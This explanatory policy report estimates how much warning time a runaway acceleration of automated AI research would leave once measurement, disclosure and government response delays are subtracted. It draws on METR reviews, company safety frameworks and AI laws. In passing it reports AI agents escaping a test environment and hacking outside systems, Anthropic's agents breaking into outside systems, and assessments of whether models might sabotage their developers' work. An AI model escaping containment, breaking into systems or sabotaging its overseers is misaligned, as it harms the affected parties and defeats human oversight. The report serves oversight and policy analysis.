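The interviews are better evidence about why researchers disagree than about how many hold each view. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and people who already took the subject seriously may have been more willing to talk. The interviewers also did not ask for probabilities or for the number of months an explosion might take.

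### Where the simulation and the forecasters disagree

The simulation's 60% assumes full automation and the experts' 20% does not, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. When METR's experts imagined AI that could replace researchers, they also thought threefold acceleration more likely than not. Their answer is only loosely comparable to the simulation's, because their question required two years of fast progress and counted growth in computing power. The clearest remaining disagreement is with the superforecasters who doubted that even this kind of AI would speed up progress so much.

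People disagree more widely about when full automation will arrive. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. Multiplying 30% by the simulation's 57% gives a 17% chance that full automation arrives by then and leads to at least three years of progress in one year.

The experts surveyed in spring 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* were asked about a broader milestone, which they expected much later. Their median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. AI could automate its own research well before then, so the two forecasts don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest very different amounts of time to prepare.

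Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would gain some of the abilities that matter here. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

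The median expert in the spring survey also predicted that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. However, Epoch AI found that a different group's median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate. The errors are a reason to give long forecasts less weight, but they concern benchmarks, not the effect of better AI on the pace of research.

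### How the evidence from 2026 changes the inputs

The bottom of the range for the initial speed-up now looks too low. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that AI already speeds up algorithmic progress there by about 2 to 2.4 times, and full automation should add to that. If the estimate is right, part of the model's sudden jump has already happened, and reaching the median of 8 times would take a further speed-up of 3.3 to 4 times.

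A role-playing exercise also suggests a gradual climb. METR (2026) had participants imagine doing research with models that could handle tasks 17 times as long as February 2026 models could. The results suggested that these models would make people about three times as productive as the February models did. Chan and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and at that rate a 17-fold increase would take about a year. This evidence is weak, since only three people took part in the main exercise.

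Software also seems to be improving faster than the model assumes. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, while Davidson and Houlden's figure is based on six months. The shorter doubling time would barely change the probabilities, because they concern multiples of the recent pace, but each "year of progress" would bring a larger improvement in AI.

The newer estimates of r are less conclusive. Ho and Whitfill's central values are at or above the simulation's median, but they do not account for a fixed supply of chips. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter to account for this. Replacing their cut with the threefold cut from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, while keeping their other adjustments, would lower the median r from 1.2 to about 0.5. With the other inputs at their medians, the first year after full automation would then bring only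 about 1.3 years of progress.

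## Subtracting measurement and reporting delays

The usable warning time is the window minus the time it takes to measure the change and tell people about it. Anthropic's progress sped up in about October 2025, but the public had no independent estimate of its new pace until METR published one on November 5, 2026. A 13-month delay would use up the whole window in the earlier example with r at 1.5, where a fully automated loop took 13 months to go from a pace of 2× to 10×. The next delay may be shorter, because a faster loop should be easier to notice.

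### From a change inside a company to public knowledge

A change of pace is hard to detect at first because measuring a trend's slope takes several models. Anthropic's old trend was about 15 index points a year and its new one is about 29, so the gap between them grows by about 1.2 points a month. Three months after the change, a model on the new trend would score only 3.5 points higher than one on the old trend. If single models often score two or three points off the trend, one high score at that stage is weak evidence of a faster pace. After nine months the gap is more than 10 points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

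Someone then has to interpret the scores. METR spent eleven weeks on this at Anthropic, and Brinsa reports that its team still did not all agree on the result. Before publication, Anthropic reviewed the text and removed what it considered confidential. The general news covered it within hours of publication, with Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) appearing the same afternoon.

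These steps account for less than three of the 13 months. The other ten or so passed before METR started work on August 12. Some of that time was probably unavoidable, because Anthropic had to produce enough models for the new trend to show. METR also thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, so the first signs of the feedback loop itself may have come later, which would make the delay in detecting it shorter than 13 months.

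Simple counts reach the public much sooner than full assessments do. In June, Anthropic published its count of merged code for the second quarter of 2026, and by July 8 Kwa had used it to estimate researchers' productivity. That was four months before METR's assessment, though the estimate relied on a disputed assumption about code quality. The September figure for how much research AI was doing with only high-level supervision was also recent, covering August. Early counts like these can justify a closer look, even if they can't establish how fast progress is.

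### How long assessments took in 2026

Several other assessments better show how long it takes to check and publish evidence once somebody has it. The quickest was METR's (2026) review of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR published its review 29 days after the date of the report version it had reviewed. A larger project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

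METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One covered automated research. The other, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the danger that models might act against their developers' intentions.

| Subject | Evidence up to | Who published, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | February 11 | METR, March 12 | 29 days |
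| Anthropic's models of mid-July | July 15 | Anthropic, August 14 | 30 days |
| AI agents inside four companies | March 16 | METR, May | 7 to 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's February argument about automated research | February | METR, May | About 3 months |
| Misalignment in the mid-July models | July 15 | METR, October 20 | 97 days |
| Automated research by the mid-July models | July 15 | METR, November 5 | 113 days |

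Redaction doesn't explain all of the delay. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, yet the review came out 67 days after Anthropic published its own version.

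Three months is short for a careful review of a company's safety case, but it is a quarter of a 12-month window. In the cases where the pace jumps at full automation, the window lasts only weeks.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

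METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because more evidence had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one. Waiting made the answer more reliable in this case. But part of the new evidence was that nothing had gone wrong, which people can learn only after taking the risk. During a rapid acceleration, such evidence would arrive too late to help.

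METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Anthropic had already announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in April. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which would have made the February argument easier to apply to the next model.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model that Anthropic's staff started using on July 16 might therefore not appear until the next edition. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

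In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months later. Early-warning thresholds are supposed to give people time to prepare before the danger is serious, so a delay this long removes much of their value even when the immediate risk is low.

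### What the public and private versions said about the pace

Some of that delay came from wording rather than measurement. In August, Anthropic told the public only that the speed-up from AI was still below 2×. In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2× and said the true figure might be higher. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

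Both versions can be accurate, but readers would draw different conclusions from them. A speed-up below 2× could be 1.2× or the 1.97× that METR calculated from one of the private indicators, and somebody planning a response would care which. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." If Anthropic had published its central estimate and its doubts in August, the public would have had a figure close to METR's about twelve weeks earlier, without any new measurements.

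Even the vague version got little attention. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the statement about research speed the day the report came out. But most of the coverage led instead with Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low," according to The Next Web, which itself thought the most serious part of the report was about biological weapons. A sign of acceleration on one page of a long document can be public for months before many people notice it.

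Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that other companies could learn from the missing material how to go faster. If so, publishing it would shorten the warning time that disclosure is meant to protect. This is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold a single estimate of the overall pace, from which a competitor would learn very little about how to match it.

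### The delay from averaging

A company's figures could be out of date even if it published them on the day it calculated them, because measures of pace are averages over some earlier period. When progress is accelerating, that average is always lower than the current pace.

The growth equation for a fully automated loop shows how much lower. In that model, the pace is inversely proportional to the time left, so it can be written as c/τ, where τ (tau) is the number of years left and c is a constant. To find the average over the past year, add up the pace from the moment when τ + 1 years were left until now. The result is c × ln((τ + 1)/τ), where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing this by the current pace, c/τ, gives:

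**share of the true pace that a one-year average shows = τ × ln((τ + 1)/τ)**

With six months left, τ is 0.5 and the share is 0.5 × ln 3, or 55%. With three months left, it is 0.25 × ln 5, or 40%. At that point, an observer using the yearly average would report a pace of 4× when the true pace was 10×.

Shorter averages are more accurate. For an average over w years, the share is (τ/w) × ln((τ + w)/τ):

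| Time left | One-year average | Three-month average | One-month average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 81% | 94% | 98% |
| 12 months | 69% | 89% | 96% |
| 6 months | 55% | 81% | 92% |
| 3 months | 40% | 69% | 86% |

In the example with r at 1.5, the true pace reaches 2× when 16.4 months are left. The yearly average doesn't reach 2× until 11 months are left, when the true pace is almost 3×. That leaves less than eight months before the pace hits 10×, instead of 13. A three-month average reaches 2× about six weeks after the true pace does.

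The drawback of short averages is that they contain less data. A company that finishes a large model every four months has no new model to score in most months, so a monthly average of model scores would show no change in those months and a large jump in the others. Monthly figures make more sense for things that change continuously, such as how much computing power AI researchers are using.

METR's 1.9× estimate for Anthropic is itself an average, the slope over the year from October 2025. If the pace jumped at the start of that year and then stayed level, it was still 1.9× at the end. If it rose linearly from 1×, it must have reached 2.8× by October 2026 to give the same average. METR's range of 1.3× to 3× includes both values, and there are too few models to tell which path Anthropic took. The formula wouldn't show which path is right either, because it assumes a fully automated loop,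 and people still do much of Anthropic's research.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test can miss fast progress once AI can do its most difficult tasks. METR's time-horizon suite measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take human experts, but it isn't reliable beyond about 16 hours. The length of tasks AI can complete has recently been doubling about every three months. At that rate, a company's best model would go from handling 16-hour tasks to 256-hour tasks in a year, but the suite could not reliably show the difference.

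In August, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased system called Model 2, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities," as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. The company's tests of hacking ability had already stopped capturing such increases in February, with Opus 4.6.

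Harder tests take a long time to build if they need human results for comparison. Suppose a new suite has 50 tasks that each take an expert 100 hours, and three experts try every task. That comes to 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half years of full-time work for one person. A large team could do it in a few months. But if task length kept doubling every three months, AI would go from 16-hour tasks to 100-hour ones in about eight months, and the new suite would soon be too easy as well.

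One way around this is to track how much less computing power AI needs each year to reach a fixed score, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes. A company can keep doing this after its best models have reached 100%. But the computing power needed to score 50% might keep falling while the best achievable score stayed at 75%, so a fall doesn't prove that AI can do anything new. The measure also compares one year with the next, so it would lag behind an acceleration, as any yearly average does.

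### Models that companies use before releasing them

People who follow AI through public releases also see older systems than the ones doing the research. Anthropic's chart of code output marks the start of internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. In its assessment, METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which let it put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

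Some models are never released. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. The public found out about Model 2 in August because Anthropic chose to include it in the risk report.

Unreleased models seem to have been only slightly ahead of public ones so far. dprkay notes that two of the unreleased models on METR's graph, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. Anthropic also judged the improvement from Mythos to Model 2 to be smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

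But a delay that is harmless now could hide much more progress if AI development accelerated. Suppose a company always uses a model internally for two months before releasing it. If progress is twice as fast as before, the public is behind by as much progress as used to take four months. If it is ten times as fast, the public is behind by what used to take 20 months. A company worried about a model's abilities might also hold it back for longer, so public releases could appear to slow down just as internal progress sped up.

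In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test AI systems before companies use them internally. This would remove the delay between internal use and outside testing, although the testing itself would still take time. Current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in research or don't specify what companies must measure.

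### How often companies would have to report

The value of frequent reports depends on the length of the window. Suppose the first sign is equally likely to appear at any point in a reporting period, and that each report comes out a month after the period ends, as Anthropic's August report did. On average, half the period passes before it ends, and the report takes another month:

| Frequency of reports | Average delay | Left of a 24-month window | Left of a 12-month window | Left of a 3-month window |
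|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 7 months | 17 months | 5 months | None |
| Quarterly | 2.5 months | 21.5 months | 9.5 months | 2 weeks |
| Monthly | 1.5 months | 22.5 months | 10.5 months | 6 weeks |

If the sign appears just after a reporting period begins, the delay is 13 months for yearly reports, 4 months for quarterly reports and 2 months for monthly reports. Yearly reports could then arrive after a 12-month window has closed, and quarterly reports after a three-month one. The table also understates the delay for yearly reports if they contain only yearly averages.

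With a 24-month window, the choice between quarterly and monthly reports hardly matters. Moving from yearly to quarterly reports shortens the average delay by four and a half months, while moving from quarterly to monthly shortens it by only one more. Monthly reporting is mainly useful if the window turns out to be very short, which nobody can rule out in advance.

An independent review would add to these delays if it started only after the company had reported. METR's review of automated research appeared 83 days after Anthropic's August report. With quarterly reports, adding 83 days would leave just under seven months of a 12-month window. It would leave nothing of a three-month window, however often the company reported. Cutting the review to 29 days, the time METR needed for the sabotage report, would save almost two months. For a company that already reports quarterly, a faster review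 would help more than monthly reports. But the sabotage review covered only one model, so 29 days might not be enough to fully assess a company's pace.

Reviewers could also start earlier by working inside the company, where they could examine the figures as they came in instead of waiting for a finished report. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace is a partial example, because METR's staff were looking at internal data until October 29 and published a week later. The assessment was fairly current, even though it came 13 months after the acceleration began.

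### Which figures a company could report quickly

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists 14 metrics, which differ a lot in how soon a company could have them:

| Metric | When a company could have the figure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| How computing power is divided among research, products and other uses | As staff submit jobs, if software sorts them by purpose | Companies also move chips for commercial reasons |
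| AI's part in major decisions | At each decision, such as approving a training run | Staff may understate it |
| How researchers spend their time | Continuously, with tracking software | Privacy, and time spent is a poor guide to results |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | After each survey | People judge their own productivity badly |
| Defects in AI-generated work | When somebody finds them | Serious defects may stay hidden for a long time |

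How a company divides its computing power is probably the best candidate for monthly reporting. Companies already track this closely to control costs, and a shift from serving customers to running AI systems that do research would be an early sign of automation. These figures are also among the most commercially sensitive, since competitors could learn from them how large a company's resources are and where it is putting them. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Companies would then have less reason to spend weeks deciding what to remove, which could shorten the delay for officials, but the public would still have to wait.

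Confidential figures are harder for outsiders to check, and a company that feared government intervention might understate how much it had automated. Independent auditors could collect some of the data themselves, using the same definitions at every company. Without common definitions, two companies could report different shares of automated research just because they divided the work into tasks differently.

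Fast reporting can't fully solve the problem, because many of these metrics describe automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn that by the time the metrics show a worrying trend, there may be much less time left to act. A small increase in AI's share of the work can also speed up research a lot. In the earlier example, where AI instantly does 90% of the work, raising its share to 95% doubles the speed of research from ten times the original speed to twenty. That five-point rise could easily be mistaken for an ordinary quarterly change.

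Somebody also has to decide what level of a metric should cause concern. Anthropic has published figures on how much research AI does and how well people can oversee it, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the company has not proposed values at which these metrics would trigger limits. Until it does, people can argue over what each new figure means. Companies and regulators could have most of that argument in advance, while a few weeks of disagreement would still do little harm.

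## Subtracting the time developers and governments need to act

A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. Responses to recent AI developments have taken from three days to more than five years. The quickest used existing government powers, while the slowest needed a new law. Response time runs from when a warning arrives to when an effective measure is in force, so it adds to the delays in measuring and reporting.

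### Recent responses and where the time went

Nobody has had to respond to runaway AI progress yet. The closest examples are responses to new models, to break-ins by AI agents and to the recent speed-up at Anthropic, along with the time it took to pass two AI laws:

| Trigger | Action | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | US Commerce Department makes it withdraw its two most advanced models, June 12 | 3 days |
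| OpenAI cannot rule out that its Astra model has critical hacking abilities, August 7, 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra with stronger protections, September 3 | 27 days |
| Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress, mid-September 2026 | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model and a 14-day wait, November 30 | 11 weeks |
| Anthropic discloses that its models broke into outside systems, July 30, 2026 | European Commission is still preparing formal investigations, December 4 | More than 18 weeks |
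| A California senator introduces SB 53, January 2025 | The law takes effect, January 2026 | About 12 months |
| European Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |

These times are only roughly comparable. US officials may have started work on their order before the launch, for example, and the Commission hasn't finished.

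A response can lose time while people notice the problem, decide what to do, act, and wait for the measure to take effect. Anthropic was slowest at the first step, noticing. Its progress sped up in about October 2025, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not publicly call for a slowdown until almost a year later. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that one reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. Anthropic later warned, in the first version of its stock-market prospectus on October 26, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, as Zinner (2026) found in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

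OpenAI decided quickly and then needed time to act. On August 7 it announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It spent most of the next four weeks on further tests and protections. The European Commission has spent its 18 weeks deciding. European lawmakers took more than three years to agree on the text of the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until two years after that.

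### What Anthropic has to do now that it has met its threshold

On November 10, Anthropic stated in another version of its prospectus that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of overall progress through automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic had leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models fell short of the threshold.

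Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. In its scaling policy, Anthropic lists what it plans to do at that point:

- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-equipped attackers
- test its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
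- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish its progress on all this, with review by at least one outside expert

These steps are sensible, but most have no deadline. The policy's few deadlines are for reports. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses much greater risks than any it has already analyzed. When one of its regular risk reports needs outside review, Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. METR's review of automated research took 83 days.

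Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, and both require a model that crosses the threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that case. It would then delay until it had caught up with them on safety.

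A third situation seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. Anthropic's promises don't cover this situation, and the company says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Its managers would then have to decide during the acceleration whether to pause, while under pressure from competitors.

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, was stricter. It committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a reasonable argument about what one company can achieve, but without an automatic pause, Anthropic would need time to decide whether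 to stop.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities into levels. In the April 2025 version, AI reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist or if, for several months, it can produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

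OpenAI's promise to halt is stronger than anything in Anthropic's current policy, but the speed test would trigger it late. In the earlier example of a fully automated loop with r at 1.5, the pace goes from 5× to 10× in 3.3 months. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would confirm that it had reached the Critical level little more than a week before the pace hit 10×. The test for a superhuman researcher could give more notice because it does not require months of results.

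Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, had a threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The company planned to review the safety case for such models before using them internally on a large scale, as well as before releasing them. Reviewing them before internal use is the right timing because internal use drives the feedback loop, but people could easily disagree about what counts as "substantially".

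Of these cases, only Astra reached the top level of its developer's own framework, though for hacking rather than research. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, that the model was Critical, the company's first at that level, and needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The gap was so short because OpenAI had been preparing since its August announcement.

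In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to a September 1 news report by Deepa Seetharaman. Two weeks is a large part of a three-month window. The case shows that a leading developer can pause when it wants to, although a visible break-in is much easier to act on than a rising trend line.

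Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and that it could handle harder tasks with less human help. We can't calculate OpenAI's response time without knowing when the tests first caused concern, but the case shows a company cancelling a major launch a few weeks beforehand. Customers did not wait long for a replacement, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

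Shelving a release is also unsuited to stopping an intelligence explosion, because a company could still use the model it withholds from customers to build the next one.

### How much time a waiting period would add

On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

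The earlier example of a company that starts at a pace of 2×, with each round 20% shorter than the last, gives a rough idea of what these waits could achieve. If every round also includes the wait, the company takes this long to complete a round at 10× or more:

| Wait before a new model joins the research | Rounds needed | Time to reach 10× |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7.8 months |
| 14 days | 3 | 9.2 months |
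| 60 days | 4 | 17 months |
| 90 days | 5 | 26 months |

A 14-day wait adds about six weeks in total. A 60-day wait more than doubles the window, because it slows each round so much that the company needs an extra one to reach 10×. The benefit grows as rounds get shorter, because 14 days is a small part of a four-month round but would double a two-week one.

These figures are probably too optimistic. The old model can keep doing research during the wait, so Anthropic would lose only part of that time, and it might use the time to plan a bigger improvement. The wait also applies only to Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's measures as first steps that it hopes to formalize. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text as its current scaling policy, so the company could presumably drop the wait without changing that policy.

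### Governments using the powers they already have

The Commerce Department has shown how fast a government can act. On June 12, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Earlier that month, a presidential order had called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, after 19 days. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

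The order is less encouraging as a precedent for stopping an intelligence explosion. Its trigger was Anthropic's public launch of a model, but a company can speed up its research without launching anything. A company may also keep using a withdrawn product for its research.

Officials who wanted to limit the research itself might struggle to find a suitable law. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no US statute explicitly mentions training runs, the allocation of computing power or limits on capability. The reader thinks the government would have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act, and that nobody has used either to control the pace of a technology. The Supreme Court has ruled 6–3 that the emergency powers act does not authorize peacetime tariffs. This is one reader's legal opinion, but it suggests a company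 could challenge such an order in court, which might delay the order for longer than it took to write.

The European Commission has a newer law and has moved more slowly. Its powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their agents. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

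Part of the difficulty may be legal. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. The same argument could come up over acceleration, since a company that uses a model only for its own research might claim the exemption. It would be better to settle that question before a warning arrives.

Voluntary agreements can be quick because they need no legal authority. On September 29, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Amodei credits it with encouraging the whole industry to accept embedded evaluators. Basu's Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) less generously summed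 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an accord might improve a government's chances of hearing a warning, but it gives officials no way to make a company slow down.

### Making a new law

The AI Act took five years partly because it covers many uses of AI in 27 countries, and partly because lawmakers added specific rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 draft had none. A narrower law can be completed faster. California's SB 53, which covers the largest AI developers, took about a year from introduction to taking effect. That year doesn't include the earlier work on a more demanding bill from the same senator, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

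In June, Amodei said that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly" and called for mandatory testing that would cover automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay goes further and outlines a five-part law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

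"Pacing the frontier" means controlling when companies in one or more countries develop AI above a given level of capability. The AI Futures Project earlier described an international plan in which countries coordinate before passing serious rules at home. Its later paper, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. This makes sense if time is short, since one legislature can act without waiting for a treaty, but it would leave developers in other countries free to continue.

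### Legal reporting deadlines that acceleration does not trigger

Governments have already written much shorter deadlines into law, but these start when something goes wrong:

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Learning of a safety incident, or having good reason to believe one has occurred |
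| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Becoming aware that a model was involved |

The EU code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

None of these deadlines applies to acceleration inside a company. If automated research raised a developer's pace from 2× to 5× in six months, with no injuries, stolen models or break-ins, the developer would have no incident to report under any of the three. It would have to report if a model escaped control and caused one of the listed harms, but by then the window might be nearly over.

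SB 53 comes closest to filling the gap. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that considered acceleration a catastrophic risk would presumably include it. But the law doesn't require developers to report their pace or how much AI contributes to their research. Chan and colleagues cite all three sets of rules as examples of reporting requirements with such gaps.

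Lawmakers could fix this fairly easily by adding a second trigger, such as a company's own determination that it has met its threshold for automated research, and keeping the 15-day deadline. Anthropic's determination would have triggered such a rule in November, whether or not the company was about to sell shares to the public. A company might put off the determination for as long as possible, so the rule would also need a figure that an auditor could check.

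### What each response leaves of the window

With quarterly reports, a warning arrives after an average of 2.5 months. Subtracting the response time as well leaves the following:

| Response | Time it takes | Left of a 24-month window | Left of a 12-month window | Left of a 3-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order under existing powers | 3 days | 21.4 months | 9.4 months | 12 days |
| Extra safeguards for one model | 27 days | 20.6 months | 8.6 months | None |
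| Voluntary slowdown by a company | 11 weeks | 19 months | 7 months | None |
| Regulator's investigation | More than 18 weeks | Under 17.5 months | Under 5.5 months | None |
| Narrow state law | 12 months | 9.5 months | None | None |
| Law like the AI Act | 63 months | None | None | None |

With two years of warning, most of these responses would arrive in time, including a new law if legislators worked as fast as California's. With one year, governments would have to rely on existing laws. With three months, only an order that somebody could issue within days would help.

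Waiting for independent confirmation would use up more of the warning time. If officials refused to act until they had seen a review that took 83 days, as METR's did, a voluntary slowdown would be in place with just over four months of a 12-month window left. No response would be ready within a three-month window. With monthly reports and no outside review, a company that needed 27 days to strengthen its safeguards would finish with nearly three weeks of the three-month window left.

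The table assumes each response works as soon as it is in force, so its numbers are best read as the most time each response could leave. In practice, an investigation doesn't slow anything down until the regulator reaches a decision or the company changes its behaviour, and a safeguard on one model may not apply to its successor.

### Whether measures have to be ready in advance

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They suggest emergency plans for several scenarios, war games, and ways to verify that companies are keeping to an agreed slowdown. They also want officials to work out procedures with data centre operators, including options to pause particular AI research jobs without shutting down the whole site.

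The response times mostly support preparing before a warning arrives. A legislature that started work when the warning arrived would be too late if the window were a year or less. It might succeed if the window were two years, but nobody will know how long the window is when it opens. A government that assumed it had two years would have no good options if it had only one.

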